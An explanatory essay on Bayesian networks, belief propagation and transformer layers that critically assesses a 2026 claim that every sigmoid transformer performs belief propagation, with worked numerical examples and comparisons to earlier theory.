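# Are Transformers Bayesian Networks? The Claimed Equivalence and What It Would Explain

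## What are Bayesian networks, belief propagation and transformers?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. A Bayesian network is a much older kind of model, in which a graph records how uncertain propositions depend on one another. Belief propagation is the standard algorithm for computing probabilities on such graphs. In March 2026, Greg Coppola claimed that every transformer with the sigmoid activation function is a Bayesian network, that each of its layers runs a round of belief propagation, and that this is why transformers work.

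### The model, the question and the algorithm

Take three yes-or-no variables about a garden one morning: whether it rained in the night ($R$), whether the sprinkler ran ($S$) and whether the grass is wet ($W$). Rain and the sprinkler each make wet grass more likely, so a Bayesian network for the garden has an arrow from $R$ to $W$ and another from $S$ to $W$. Each variable has a probability table given its parents, which are the variables whose arrows point at it. Suppose $P(R=1)=0.2$ and $P(S=1)=0.3$, and suppose the grass is wet with probability 0.05 if neither happened, 0.9 after rain alone, 0.8 after the sprinkler alone and 0.99 after both. Multiplying the tables gives the joint distribution, which is the probability of every combination of values:

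$$P(R,S,W)=P(R)\,P(S)\,P(W\mid R,S).$$

The textbook section *Belief Networks* (another name for the same thing) defines the general case as a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are random variables, with

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(X_i\mid \mathrm{parents}(X_i)).$$

By the chain rule of probability, any joint distribution can be written as a product in which each variable depends on every variable before it, so a network with every possible arrow rules nothing out. A Bayesian network constrains the distribution only by leaving arrows out. In the garden example, the missing arrow between $R$ and $S$ amounts to a claim that rain and the sprinkler are independent, which could be false (perhaps the owner checks the forecast). Missing arrows also reduce how many numbers a large model needs. Thirty yes-or-no variables with at most two parents each need at most 120 numbers, while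 a full table over the same thirty, or a network with every possible arrow, needs about a billion.

The joint distribution is the model, and we can use it to answer many questions, such as how likely it is that it rained, given that the grass is wet. The rows of the joint distribution with $W=1$ add up to 0.4054, and the rows among them with rain add up to 0.1854, so the probability of rain is 0.1854/0.4054, or 0.457. This is a posterior, a probability after taking evidence into account. If we then learn that the sprinkler ran, the posterior for rain falls to 0.236, because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass.

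The procedure that computes the answer is distinct from both the model and the answer. Adding up rows works for three variables, but the number of rows doubles with each new variable, so practical algorithms use the structure of the graph to avoid most of the work. Two algorithms can agree on every answer without sharing any intermediate steps. Pearl (1986) distinguished the model from the procedure in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, where a belief network can simply represent what an expert knows about a domain, and becomes a computational architecture only if its links also direct the flow of data. "A transformer is a Bayesian network" sounds like a statement about models, while "a transformer layer is a round of belief propagation" is a statement about an algorithm, so evidence for one need not support the other.

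Most modern accounts of belief propagation use a looser notation than the Bayesian network. Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss (2004), in *Constructing Free Energy Approximations and Generalized Belief Propagation Algorithms*, start from a distribution of the form

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_a f_a(x_a),$$

where each factor $f_a$ is a non-negative function of some of the variables and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A factor graph draws this as one node per variable and one node per factor, with an edge wherever a variable is an argument of a factor. Bayesian networks convert directly. Each probability table becomes a factor, and $Z$ is 1 as long as there is no evidence to add. The garden has one factor on $R$, one on $S$ and one on all three variables. The conversion drops the arrows, and it also drops the requirement that the entries be probabilities: multiplying a whole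 factor by ten changes $Z$ and nothing else.

### Belief propagation

Belief propagation (BP) computes the marginal probability of each variable, meaning its probability once all the other variables have been summed out. It does so by passing short lists of numbers, the messages, along the edges of the factor graph. For a yes-or-no variable a message has two entries, one for each value. There is one rule for each direction. In the notation of Yedidia and colleagues, the message from variable $i$ to factor $a$ is the product of the messages that reached $i$ from its other factors:

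$$n_{i\to a}(x_i)=\prod_{c\in N(i)\setminus a} m_{c\to i}(x_i).$$

The message from factor $a$ to variable $i$ is the factor's own table times the messages from its other variables, with those other variables then summed out:

$$m_{a\to i}(x_i)=\sum_{x_a\setminus x_i} f_a(x_a)\prod_{j\in N(a)\setminus i} n_{j\to a}(x_j).$$

Here $N(i)\setminus a$ means the neighbours of $i$ except $a$. All messages usually start at 1. Once they stop changing, the belief at a variable, which is BP's estimate of its marginal, is the product of every message that reached it, scaled to sum to one:

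$$b_i(x_i)\propto\prod_{a\in N(i)} m_{a\to i}(x_i).$$

The smallest nontrivial example has two variables joined by a single factor with the table $f_{00}=0.9$, $f_{01}=0.3$, $f_{10}=0.2$, $f_{11}=0.6$, where the first subscript is the value of the first variable. Neither variable has any other factor, so each sends the neutral message (1, 1). The factor's message to the first variable is $0.9+0.3=1.2$ for the value 0 and $0.2+0.6=0.8$ for the value 1, which scales to 0.60 and 0.40. Its message to the second variable is 1.1 and 0.9, which scales to 0.55 and 0.45. One round of messages therefore gives the exact answers, $P(\text{first}=1)=0.40$ and $P(\text{second}=1)=0.45$, which match those found by dividing the four table entries by their total of 2.0 and adding them up directly.

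Evidence about the second variable enters as an extra factor with entries (0.2, 0.8). The message to the first variable becomes $0.9\times0.2+0.3\times0.8=0.42$ for the value 0 and $0.2\times0.2+0.6\times0.8=0.52$ for the value 1, so the probability that the first variable is 1 rises from 0.40 to $0.52/0.94=0.553$. The table linking the two variables determines how much the evidence changes this probability.

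The exclusions in the two rules ($\setminus a$ and $\setminus i$) look like bookkeeping, but the algorithm gives wrong answers without them. Let $A$ have evidence of 0.8 in its favour, let $B$ be neutral, and let the factor between them force the two to be equal, with an entry of 1 where the values match and 0 where they differ. The right answer is 0.8 for both. Under the BP rules $A$'s evidence crosses to $B$, whose belief becomes 0.8, and the message back to $A$ is still neutral, because $B$ has nothing to pass on except what came over that same edge. Suppose instead that $B$ returned its whole belief. $A$ would then multiply its own 0.8 by a second 0.8 that is only its own evidence coming back, and would end up at

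$$\frac{0.8\times0.8}{0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2}=0.941.$$

A second exchange of the same kind gives 0.985 and a third gives 0.996. $A$ heads towards certainty on the strength of one observation.

On a tree, which is a graph without cycles, these exclusions are all the protection the algorithm needs. Cutting any edge of a tree leaves two pieces with no other connection between them, so the message across that edge can summarise everything on the far side exactly, and no piece of evidence has a second route by which to return. Yedidia and colleagues show this on a distribution over four variables with the factors $f_A(x_1,x_2)$, $f_B(x_2,x_3,x_4)$ and $f_C(x_4)$. Substituting the message rules into one another, starting from $x_1$ and working outwards, gives

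$$b_1(x_1)\propto\sum_{x_2,x_3,x_4} f_A(x_1,x_2)\,f_B(x_2,x_3,x_4)\,f_C(x_4),$$

which is the marginal by definition. The saving comes from the order of the work, since BP sums out the distant variables first and reuses the result. Eaton (2022), in *Belief propagation generalizes backpropagation*, points out that on a graph without loops a single forward pass and a single backward pass finish the job, after which further updates change nothing. If all the messages update at once instead, evidence moves one step per round, and the number of rounds has to match the longest path in the tree.

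The same rules can run on a graph with cycles, where the algorithm is called loopy BP. Evidence can then travel around a cycle and return through a different neighbour, so the exclusions don't stop it from being counted again. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ form a triangle in which each pair must be equal, and only $A$ has evidence, of 0.8, then the correct answer is 0.8 for all three. Loopy BP puts $A$ at 0.985 once the messages have gone all the way around in both directions, and at 0.999 after a second trip. The error is much smaller when the links are weaker. If each pair only tends to agree, with factor entries of 0.7 for matching values and 0.3 for differing ones, the returning evidence weakens at every step, the messages settle, and $A$ ends at 0.824, compared with the exact 0.8.

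In *Characterization of belief propagation and its generalizations*, Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss (2001) described BP as an algorithm designed for singly connected graphs that also works well in many applications with loops. In a 2004 report, they added that BP has no guarantees on graphs with loops, where the results are sometimes poor and the messages sometimes never converge.

They also give a partial explanation of the successes, which comes from physics. The true distribution is the one that minimises a quantity called the free energy, which is the average energy (here, minus the logarithm of the factors) less the entropy. The entropy of a joint distribution over many variables is generally too expensive to compute. The Bethe approximation replaces it with a combination of small local entropies,

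$$H_{\text{Bethe}}=\sum_a H(b_a)-\sum_i (d_i-1)\,H(b_i),$$

where $b_a$ is the joint belief over the variables of factor $a$, and $d_i$ is the number of factors that touch variable $i$. The second sum corrects for counting each variable once per factor. On a tree the formula is exact. On a graph with loops it generally isn't, and Yedidia and colleagues proved that the fixed points of BP are the stationary points of the Bethe free energy. So if loopy BP settles, it settles on a solution to an approximate problem that physicists have used with success for a long time. How close that solution lies to the true marginals depends on the graph and the factors.

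### Adding evidence in log-odds

The belief rule is simpler for yes-or-no variables. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability $p$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is zero at $p=0.5$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts log-odds back to a probability. Because multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, the log-odds of a belief is the sum of the log-odds of the messages that reach the variable.

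Suppose one piece of evidence, taken alone, makes a proposition 0.8 likely and another makes it 0.4 likely. Their log-odds are 1.386 and −0.405, the sum is 0.981, and the sigmoid of 0.981 is 0.727. Without logarithms the same calculation reads

$$\sigma(\mathrm{logit}\,m_0+\mathrm{logit}\,m_1)=\frac{m_0m_1}{m_0m_1+(1-m_0)(1-m_1)}=\frac{0.32}{0.32+0.12}=0.727.$$

The formula is correct only under some conditions, and they are easy to lose sight of because the arithmetic goes through regardless.

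- Both numbers have to concern the same proposition. If 0.8 and 0.4 were the probabilities of two separate and independent propositions, the chance that both hold would be 0.32 and the chance that at least one holds would be 0.88. Neither is 0.727.
- The two pieces of evidence have to be independent, given whether the proposition is true. Two independent witnesses who each make it 0.8 likely together make it 0.941 likely. One witness heard twice also produces 0.941 from the formula, and this is exactly the echo error from above.
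- The prior has to be even. If the proposition had a prior probability of 0.2, and both 0.8 and 0.4 already took that prior into account, then adding them counts it twice. Subtracting the prior's log-odds once gives 0.914.

The sum also covers only half of BP, the half that happens at the variables. At the factors a message has to pass through a table. In the two-variable example, if the second variable sends a probability $p$ for its value 1, the log-odds that reaches the first variable is

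$$\log\frac{f_{10}(1-p)+f_{11}\,p}{f_{00}(1-p)+f_{01}\,p}.$$

This keeps the first variable's probability between 0.182 and 0.667, however strong the evidence about the second variable becomes. A factor passes on a neighbour's log-odds unchanged if it forces the two variables to be equal. With most other factor tables, adding the neighbours' log-odds directly gives the wrong posterior.

### One layer of a transformer

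A transformer language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token to a vector, a list of numbers, and carries one vector at each position through a stack of layers (GPT-3 had 96). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It can have tens of thousands of entries in a large model. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it out.

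The first step of a layer is attention, the only step that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, which work in parallel. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. A head uses learned matrices to compute a query $q_i=W_Qx_i$, a key $k_i=W_Kx_i$ and a value $v_i=W_Vx_i$ at every position. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores to positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

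$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},\qquad r_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,v_j.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and the sums stop at $i$ because a language model predicts each token from the text before it. The softmax converts the scores to weights. A final matrix $W_O$ maps $r_i$ back to the width of the residual stream, and the outputs of all the heads add together.

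If the scores for two positions are 2 and 0, for instance, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If one entry of the value vector is 0.8 at the first position and 0.4 at the second, the head's result for that entry is 0.75. If the entry is 0.8 at both positions, the result is 0.8 whatever the weights, whereas two independent pieces of evidence at 0.8 would combine to 0.941. A single head averages values, while the transformer adds the outputs of different heads together and adds each layer's output to the stream.

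Elhage and colleagues emphasise that where a head reads from is separable from what it reads. The weight $A_{ij}$ depends on positions $i$ and $j$ and, through the denominator, on the competing positions, but the value $v_j$ depends only on position $j$. Every position $i$ that attends to $j$ through that head therefore receives the same vector, scaled by $A_{ij}$.

The second step is the feed-forward network (FFN), which Elhage and colleagues call the MLP. It applies the same small network to each position separately:

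$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=W_2\,\phi(W_1x+b_1)+b_2,$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each entry. There are typically four times as many of these entries, the neurons, as there are dimensions in the residual stream. In a sigmoid transformer $\phi$ is the sigmoid, the same function that converts log-odds to a probability, and this is why Coppola's claim concerns that case. Current large language models use other functions, whose outputs can be larger than 1.

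Both steps usually work on a normalised copy of the stream. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Before that learned part, (1, 3) and (10, 30) both come out as (−1, 1), so the overall size of the vector is lost to the step that follows, although the stream itself keeps it. With $\mathcal{N}$ for the normalisation and $h$ for the heads, a whole layer in the arrangement common today is

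$$u_i=x_i+\sum_h W_O^h\sum_{j\le i}A^h_{ij}W_V^h\,\mathcal{N}(x_j),\qquad x_i'=u_i+\mathrm{FFN}(\mathcal{N}(u_i)),$$

with the attention weights computed from the normalised vectors as well. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their analysis, on the grounds that up to a variable scaling it can merge into the neighbouring weights. That is reasonable for tracing which components influence which. It's less safe for a claim that a layer's output equals a particular probability, since there the scaling matters.

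After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores into a probability distribution over the next token. Machine-learning researchers also call these scores logits, though a single score is not the log-odds of its token. Only differences between scores affect the output. Elhage and colleagues observe that a transformer with no layers predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the best it can do is reproduce how often each token follows the current one, as "Obama" often follows "Barack".

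Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. The training objective requires only the final output to be a probability distribution. Entries of the residual stream can be negative or far larger than 1, and interpreting them as beliefs about particular propositions requires further argument or measurement.

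## In what senses could a transformer be a Bayesian network?

Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, applies the phrase to every sigmoid transformer, whatever its weights. It could mean at least four things:

- The model's distribution over text is a Bayesian network whose nodes are tokens.
- The model's computation is a Bayesian network whose nodes are activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an output.
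- The forward pass, meaning one run of the model from input to output, carries out an inference algorithm such as belief propagation on some graphical model.
- The trained model's predictions are close to the posteriors of some probabilistic model, however it arrives at them.

The statements about tokens and activations follow from definitions and need no experiment. The statements about the forward pass and predictions could be false, and neither implies the other. Coppola's theorem concerns the forward pass, while his main experiment on posteriors measures predictions.

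### Tokens as nodes

Multiplying a language model's next-token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

This is the chain rule again, so the model is a Bayesian network with an arrow from every token to every later one. *RNADE* (2013), a paper on estimating distributions with neural networks, explicitly makes this connection. Models of this kind are called autoregressive. They make no independence assumption because no arrow is missing, as Khapra notes in the course *CS7015 (Deep Learning)*.

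Cruder models have more informative graphs. For example, the graph of a transformer with no layers is a chain, which implies, falsely, that once we know the current token of a text, the earlier ones don't help predict the next. Attention layers add the other arrows, so the graph no longer implies this. A full transformer's graph lacks arrows only when the text is longer than the context window, the maximum length the model can read.

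The graph also leaves out whatever makes transformers good at prediction. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a full table for the third token given the first two would have about 125 trillion entries, and each further token multiplies that by 50,000. Such tables are impractical, as the course notes *Autoregressive models* point out, so a model has to use a formula instead. One simple formula for yes-or-no variables is a logistic regression, the sigmoid of a weighted sum of the earlier variables. A model built from these regressions is usually called a fully visible sigmoid belief network, the name used in *RNADE*. A transformer is a far more elaborate formula for the same kind of conditional probability. Both models have an arrow from every variable to every later one, so the graph can't explain why the transformer predicts so much better.

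### Activations as nodes

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer as a structural causal model. In such a model, some variables are set from outside, with a probability distribution over their values, and each of the others is a fixed function of its parents. A transformer's input is set from outside, and it determines the attention outputs, FFN outputs, residual stream vectors and final scores. Arrows run in the order of computation, and never from a later position to an earlier one.

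We can turn this into a Bayesian network by giving each activation a conditional distribution that puts probability 1 on the value its function returns. All the uncertainty then lies in the input. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes the same point about a small example network, where nothing is random once the input and any intervention are fixed.

I don't think this tells us much about inference. Given the input, the posterior for every activation puts all its probability on one value, which the forward pass computes by evaluating the functions in order. By the same standard, a spreadsheet performs exact Bayesian inference on the graph of its cells. McGrath and colleagues say that the framework applies to deterministic feed-forward networks in general, and that they aren't claiming networks form causal models of their training data.

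The causal model does support intervention. An experimenter can overwrite an activation, leave every other function alone and recompute everything downstream. Finding that an effect exists is rarely informative. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that interventions on single neurons show a causal link to every neuron downstream, and so reproduce the architecture. The sizes of the effects can be surprising, though. McGrath and colleagues took a language model with 7 billion parameters and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on a different prompt. They expected the score of the model's top token to fall by at least as much as the layer had directly contributed to it. For most prompts and layers, it fell by less. In the attention layers they examined closely, a later attention layer had increased its contribution and partly made up the loss.

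This is a real finding about how the parts of a model interact, but it doesn't match any activation to a proposition such as "it rained in the night", and the causal model doesn't require such a match. One way to test for a match is causal abstraction, which compares interventions on a network with interventions on a simpler causal model.

### The forward pass as inference

The claim about the forward pass requires much more. It requires specifying a graphical model, identifying which activations hold which messages or beliefs, and showing that each step of the forward pass computes what the algorithm would compute. The specification also has to do more than redescribe the computation, because otherwise the deterministic graph above would satisfy the claim for any transformer, and for any spreadsheet too. A graph written down beforehand would meet this requirement, and a graph recovered from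 the weights might too, if it led to further predictions that could turn out wrong.

Researchers were comparing ordinary neural networks with Bayesian networks long before transformers existed. Neal (1992), in *Connectionist learning of belief networks*, defined the sigmoid belief network, in which every unit $S_i$ is a random variable with the value 0 or 1 and

$$P(S_i=1\mid \text{earlier units})=\sigma\Big(b_i+\sum_{j<i}w_{ij}S_j\Big).$$

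Some units are visible, meaning that the data supply their values, and the rest are hidden. Neal trained these networks with Gibbs sampling, which redraws each hidden unit in turn given the current values of all the others. He found that they learned a small test distribution faster than Boltzmann machines, a related type of network with undirected connections. He also showed that with $2^k$ hidden units a sigmoid belief network can approximate any distribution over $k$ visible ones as closely as we like. The number of hidden units in this result grows exponentially with $k$, and the result doesn't imply that training will find the right weights.

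Neal's formula has the same form as the formula for a neuron in an ordinary sigmoid network, but he concluded that the two kinds of network are essentially equivalent only if they have no hidden units. A hidden unit in the belief network is a random bit, while a hidden neuron in the ordinary network passes on a fixed real number.

A belief network and an ordinary network with the same graph and weights can give quite different probabilities. Let a hidden unit $H$ be on with probability 0.5, and let the output $Y$ have log-odds of $-2+6H$. In the belief network, $Y$ is 1 with probability $\sigma(-2)=0.119$ if $H$ is off and $\sigma(4)=0.982$ if it is on, so overall $P(Y=1)=0.551$. The ordinary network puts the average value of $H$ into the formula and gets $\sigma(-2+6\times0.5)=\sigma(1)=0.731$.

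So a sigmoid network can satisfy the definition of a Bayesian network even though its forward pass computes the wrong probabilities for that Bayesian network. Showing that the sigmoid gives a conditional probability at each node is therefore not enough to show that the network performs inference.

Perhaps the forward pass is at least a recognised approximation? The natural candidate is mean-field inference, which treats the hidden units as independent and looks for the best probability $\mu_i$ for each. In 1996 Saul, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Mean Field Theory for Sigmoid Belief Networks*, derived the equation that these probabilities have to satisfy:

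$$\mu_i=\sigma\Big(h_i+\sum_j\big[J_{ij}\mu_j+J_{ji}(\mu_j-\xi_j)+K_{ji}\big]\Big).$$

Here $J_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$, $h_i$ is the bias, and $\xi_j$ is an extra parameter that the method tunes. An ordinary neuron computes the terms $h_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}\mu_j$ from its parents. The remaining terms bring in information from the unit's children and, through $K_{ji}$, from the children's other parents. This last kind of influence lowered the probability of rain in the garden example once we knew the sprinkler had run. A plain forward pass has no counterpart to it. The mean-field method also updates the probabilities repeatedly until they settle, whereas the forward pass computes each value once.

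The full method works well in some cases. Saul and colleagues tested it on 10,000 small random networks with weights between −1 and 1, where they could calculate the exact likelihood of a chosen pattern. The method's lower bound on the log-likelihood was off by 1.6% on average. On images of handwritten digits, classifiers trained with it misclassified 4.6% of the test set, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network trained by backpropagation. But they point out that approximating likelihoods to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard, so no guarantee can cover every network, and that the approximation is bound to fail where units are strongly correlated. These results support mean-field inference as a method, but they are not evidence that a standard forward pass performs it.

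Li, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models*, took the opposite approach. They kept the forward pass as it is and looked for a different graph on which it would be exact. The construction has two steps:

1. Wherever a hidden unit feeds several others, give each of them a separate copy of it, along with separate copies of everything upstream. This removes the cycles and leaves a tree for each output.
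2. Replace each of these copies with $L$ further copies, again with everything upstream, and divide the weight on each connection by $L$.

As $L$ grows, a unit receives a value closer to its parent's average, instead of one random bit. In the example above, $P(Y=1)$ is 0.551 with 1 copy of $H$, 0.641 with 2, 0.699 with 10 and 0.727 with 100, approaching the ordinary network's 0.731.

Li and colleagues prove their result for an undirected version of the tree, whose values at finite $L$ differ but whose limit is the same. There, each copy of a parent that is on with probability $p$ multiplies the odds of the child by $1-p+pe^{w/L}$, where $w$ is the original weight. For $L$ copies,

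$$\big(1-p+pe^{w/L}\big)^L\to e^{wp}\quad\text{as }L\to\infty,$$

so the parent adds $wp$ to the child's log-odds, which is exactly what the neuron computes. The first theorem states that, given the input, the probability of each unit in the infinite tree equals the activation of the matching neuron. The second theorem extends the match to training: the gradient of the tree's log-likelihood equals the gradient of the network's usual cross-entropy loss. (None of this makes the model a Bayesian neural network, which is a different idea, with a probability distribution over the weights.)

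I think this is the best older precedent for the claim that a forward pass is exact inference. The proof covers sigmoid activations. Li and colleagues only sketch an extension to ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, and they leave the formal treatment of normalisation to future work. They don't treat attention. The tree has a fixed weight on every connection, while a transformer recomputes its attention weights for each input, so the result doesn't extend to transformers without a further argument.

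The tree also comes from the network itself, and it exists for any weights, including random ones. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think the hidden units stand for anything in the data. Li and colleagues argue for the theorem's usefulness in other ways, for instance by using the tree to justify a sampling method that fine-tunes a trained network's probabilities. The method's results were mixed. On synthetic data from a Bayesian network with small weights, one setting reduced the average error in predicted probabilities from 0.034 to 0.024. With large weights, the same setting increased it from 0.055 to 0.073.

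### Predictions as posteriors

A claim about predictions is easier to test. We compare the model's output with the correct posterior in a case where that posterior is known. Proposals that language models learn from examples in a prompt by approximating Bayesian inference are often claims of this kind, which can be true whatever happens inside the model.

In the triangle of variables $A$, $B$ and $C$, each pair tends to agree, with factor entries of 0.7 and 0.3. If only $A$ has evidence, and that evidence alone makes $A$ true with probability $e$, the exact posterior is $e$ for $A$ and $0.237+0.526e$ for $B$. Both are linear in $e$, so a linear regression with enough examples of evidence and outcomes would learn them and give the right posterior for any $e$ without passing messages. At $e=0.8$, the exact posteriors are 0.8 and 0.658. Loopy BP gives 0.824 and 0.671, so a system that ran it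 would be less accurate than the regression.

The regression can be described as BP on a smaller graph, but defending the claim this way means choosing the graph after seeing the computation. If we sum out $C$, a single factor with entries of 0.763 and 0.237 connects $A$ and $B$, and the regression's arithmetic for $B$ is the same as the message across that factor.

The same gap affects Coppola's evidence from training. He trained a transformer with about 5,000 parameters on 18,000 random factor graphs, each with two variables and one factor, and tested it on 2,000 more. Its outputs differed from the exact posteriors by 0.00075 on average, and Coppola concludes that training had found the mechanism of belief propagation. But the test compared only outputs, so any network that closely approximated the exact posterior, which for the first variable is $(f_{10}+f_{11})/(f_{00}+f_{01}+f_{10}+f_{11})$,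 would score just as well. Better evidence would come from finding belief propagation's messages in the activations and changing them, or from graphs with cycles, where belief propagation makes characteristic errors that a network could reproduce or avoid.

The implication also fails in the other direction. A sigmoid network with random weights performs exact inference on its own infinite tree, according to Li and colleagues' theorem, but its predictions about any real data are worthless.

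## Is every transformer already running belief propagation?

Coppola's general theorem turns any sigmoid transformer into a factor graph. He calls this the implicit factor graph and writes it as $G(W)$, where $W$ stands for the transformer's weights. The recipe has three parts:

- Each token position becomes a variable. The belief about that variable is whatever number the residual stream currently holds at that position, in what he calls the relevant dimension.
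- Each attention weight becomes an edge. If position $j$ attends to position $k$, the graph has an edge from $k$ to $j$, and the attention weight is its strength.
- The FFN weights become factors. Each factor has three parameters: $w_0$ and $w_1$ set how much two sources of evidence count, and $b$ is a prior bias.

According to the theorem, one layer of the transformer is then one round of weighted belief propagation on $G(W)$, even if the weights are random. An update rule that fits this description is

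$$m_{\text{new}}=\sigma\big(w_0\,\mathrm{logit}\,m_0+w_1\,\mathrm{logit}\,m_1+b\big),$$

which becomes the plain sum of log-odds when $w_0=w_1=1$ and $b=0$.

Coppola calls the proof definitional, because he constructs $G(W)$ so that the two computations coincide. He anticipates the objection that such a proof shows nothing, and replies that the theorem is informative because it identifies the transformer as an inference algorithm, which nobody designed it to be. He lists three properties he believes hold for any weights: the sigmoid FFN computes the factor exactly, attention delivers each neighbour's belief to the right place, and the residual stream holds all the inputs before the FFN combines them.

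### A proof by definition

Coppola also wrote the proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs that a computer can check. In March 2026, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News reported that the Lean proof of the general theorem is `rfl`, a command that succeeds when both sides of an equation reduce to the same expression. According to the commenter, Coppola defined a transformer's forward pass, defined a BP forward pass with the same operations, and wrapped the weights in a structure called `implicitGraph`, so Lean had little left to check.

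A short proof isn't a fault in itself, because an equation between two procedures with separate origins can be surprising however easy it is to verify. The result's significance depends on whether BP was defined independently of the transformer. The standard definition has factor tables, sums over the values of neighbouring variables, and messages that leave out whatever came from their recipient, and a proof that every sigmoid transformer layer carries out that procedure would be remarkable.

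The commenter and Coppola disagree about whether the identification is informative, not really about how the proof works, since Coppola himself writes that the computations are the same by construction. Some identifications are informative, such as the proof by Yedidia and colleagues that the fixed points of BP are the stationary points of the Bethe free energy. The algorithm and the free energy each already had a definition, so the claim could have been false. Li and colleagues took the probabilities in their infinite tree from the standard definition of a Markov network (an undirected graphical model), and those probabilities matched the neurons' activations only in a limit. The claim about $G(W)$ could not have failed in a comparable way.

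The same arithmetic fits other descriptions. The online notes *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023) treat attention as kernel smoothing, which estimates a value at one point by averaging the values at similar points. This description holds for any weights too, but it has had a practical use. According to the notes, Tsai and colleagues, who seem to have published the idea first in 2019, showed that standard kernel methods could improve the attention in language models of the time. So a redescription that is true by definition can still be useful if it leads to new results.

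### Comparing a layer with the standard algorithm

Coppola's three facts are more specific than the theorem, and we can check them against the standard definitions of the transformer layer and the BP rules.

An ordinary sigmoid neuron applies the sigmoid to a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, whereas the update rule applies it to a weighted sum of their log-odds. Suppose the stream holds the probabilities 0.8 and 0.4. A neuron with both weights at 1 and no bias returns $\sigma(1.2)=0.769$, while the update rule gives 0.727. If the stream holds log-odds instead, the neuron does return 0.727, but that is a probability, and the next layer's input would have to be log-odds again. With suitable weights, a wide FFN can approximate the conversion from probabilities to log-odds, but the theorem is supposed to hold for all weights.

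The layer also adds the FFN's output to the stream instead of overwriting the old value. If the old belief was 0.5, adding an output of 0.727 gives 1.227, which isn't a probability and has no logit. The theorem can therefore hold exactly only for a simplified layer, or if "belief" can mean any number.

The weights $w_0$ and $w_1$ cause a separate problem. Let $r=p/(1-p)$ be the odds that a neighbouring variable sends. After passing through a factor table, BP's message has the odds

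$$\frac{f_{10}+f_{11}r}{f_{00}+f_{01}r},$$

while a weight of $w$ on the log-odds produces odds proportional to $r^w$. The two expressions can agree for every $r$ only if $w$ is 1, −1 or 0. For any other weight, no factor table between the two variables produces the message. A weight of 2, for instance, turns a message of 0.8 into 0.941, which is the same mistake as hearing one witness twice. A modified algorithm with such weights could have a justification of its own, but the theorem doesn't provide one. It applies equally to a transformer that double-counts all its evidence.

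Attention has a similar problem. A head returns a weighted average, so it delivers one neighbour's belief intact only if nearly all its attention falls on that neighbour. A head with random weights may spread its attention evenly over a hundred positions, and the FFN can't recover the individual values from their average. A head also sends the same content to every receiving position, so it can't apply BP's exclusions, which require a different message for each neighbour.

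In a language model, positions attend only to themselves and earlier positions. This stops $A$'s evidence from returning to it through a later $B$, but it also stops $B$'s own evidence from reaching $A$. If a text mentions rain first and wet grass later, the belief at the rain position can't rise from 0.2 to 0.457 as it should in the garden example. The model may well compute the right posterior at a later position, but not at the rain position, where $G(W)$ would put it.

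The remaining claim, that the residual stream holds all the inputs before the FFN runs, is correct. But any function with two inputs, including ordinary addition, must also have both inputs before it can run.

### Which distribution, and which graph?

Belief propagation estimates the marginals of a given distribution. For the general theorem, Coppola doesn't fix a distribution in advance and compare the transformer's output with its marginals, so a belief of 0.7 can't be right or wrong.

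Finding a distribution afterwards whose marginals match a transformer's outputs doesn't show that the transformer runs BP, because such a distribution always exists. Suppose a program, even a random number generator, outputs numbers $b_1,\dots,b_n$ between 0 and 1. If we give each of $n$ binary variables a single factor with the entries $(1-b_i,\,b_i)$ and leave the variables unconnected, the marginals are exactly the program's outputs, and BP finds them in one round.

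Requiring a single distribution for all inputs is a much stronger condition. In the garden, if the probability of rain is 0.457 given wet grass, it must be 0.025 given dry grass, because the two posteriors, weighted by how often the grass is wet or dry, must average to the prior of 0.2. If the graph can change with the evidence, the two posteriors can take any values.

The edges of $G(W)$ are attention weights, so the graph depends on the text as well as the model's weights, although the notation shows only $W$. Changing one token can change the queries and keys, and therefore the strengths of the edges. Ordinary evidence doesn't change how variables are linked. In the two-variable example, learning about the second variable added a factor but didn't change the table linking the two variables.

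One reasonable defence of edges that depend on the input is to treat the tokens as observed and let the beliefs concern other, hidden variables. Conditional random fields do this, since their factors may depend on the observed input and they don't model the input's probability. Li and colleagues point out that their infinite tree is a conditional random field, though its edges have fixed weights. The derivation in *Neural expectation-maximization and meta-models* (2026) goes further by treating the graph's structure as unknown, so that repeated self-attention infers the hidden variables and the links between them at the same time. But it starts from a stated set of pairwise factors and reaches attention's weighted average through an approximation. It also uses max-product BP, which looks for the most probable values instead of the marginals.

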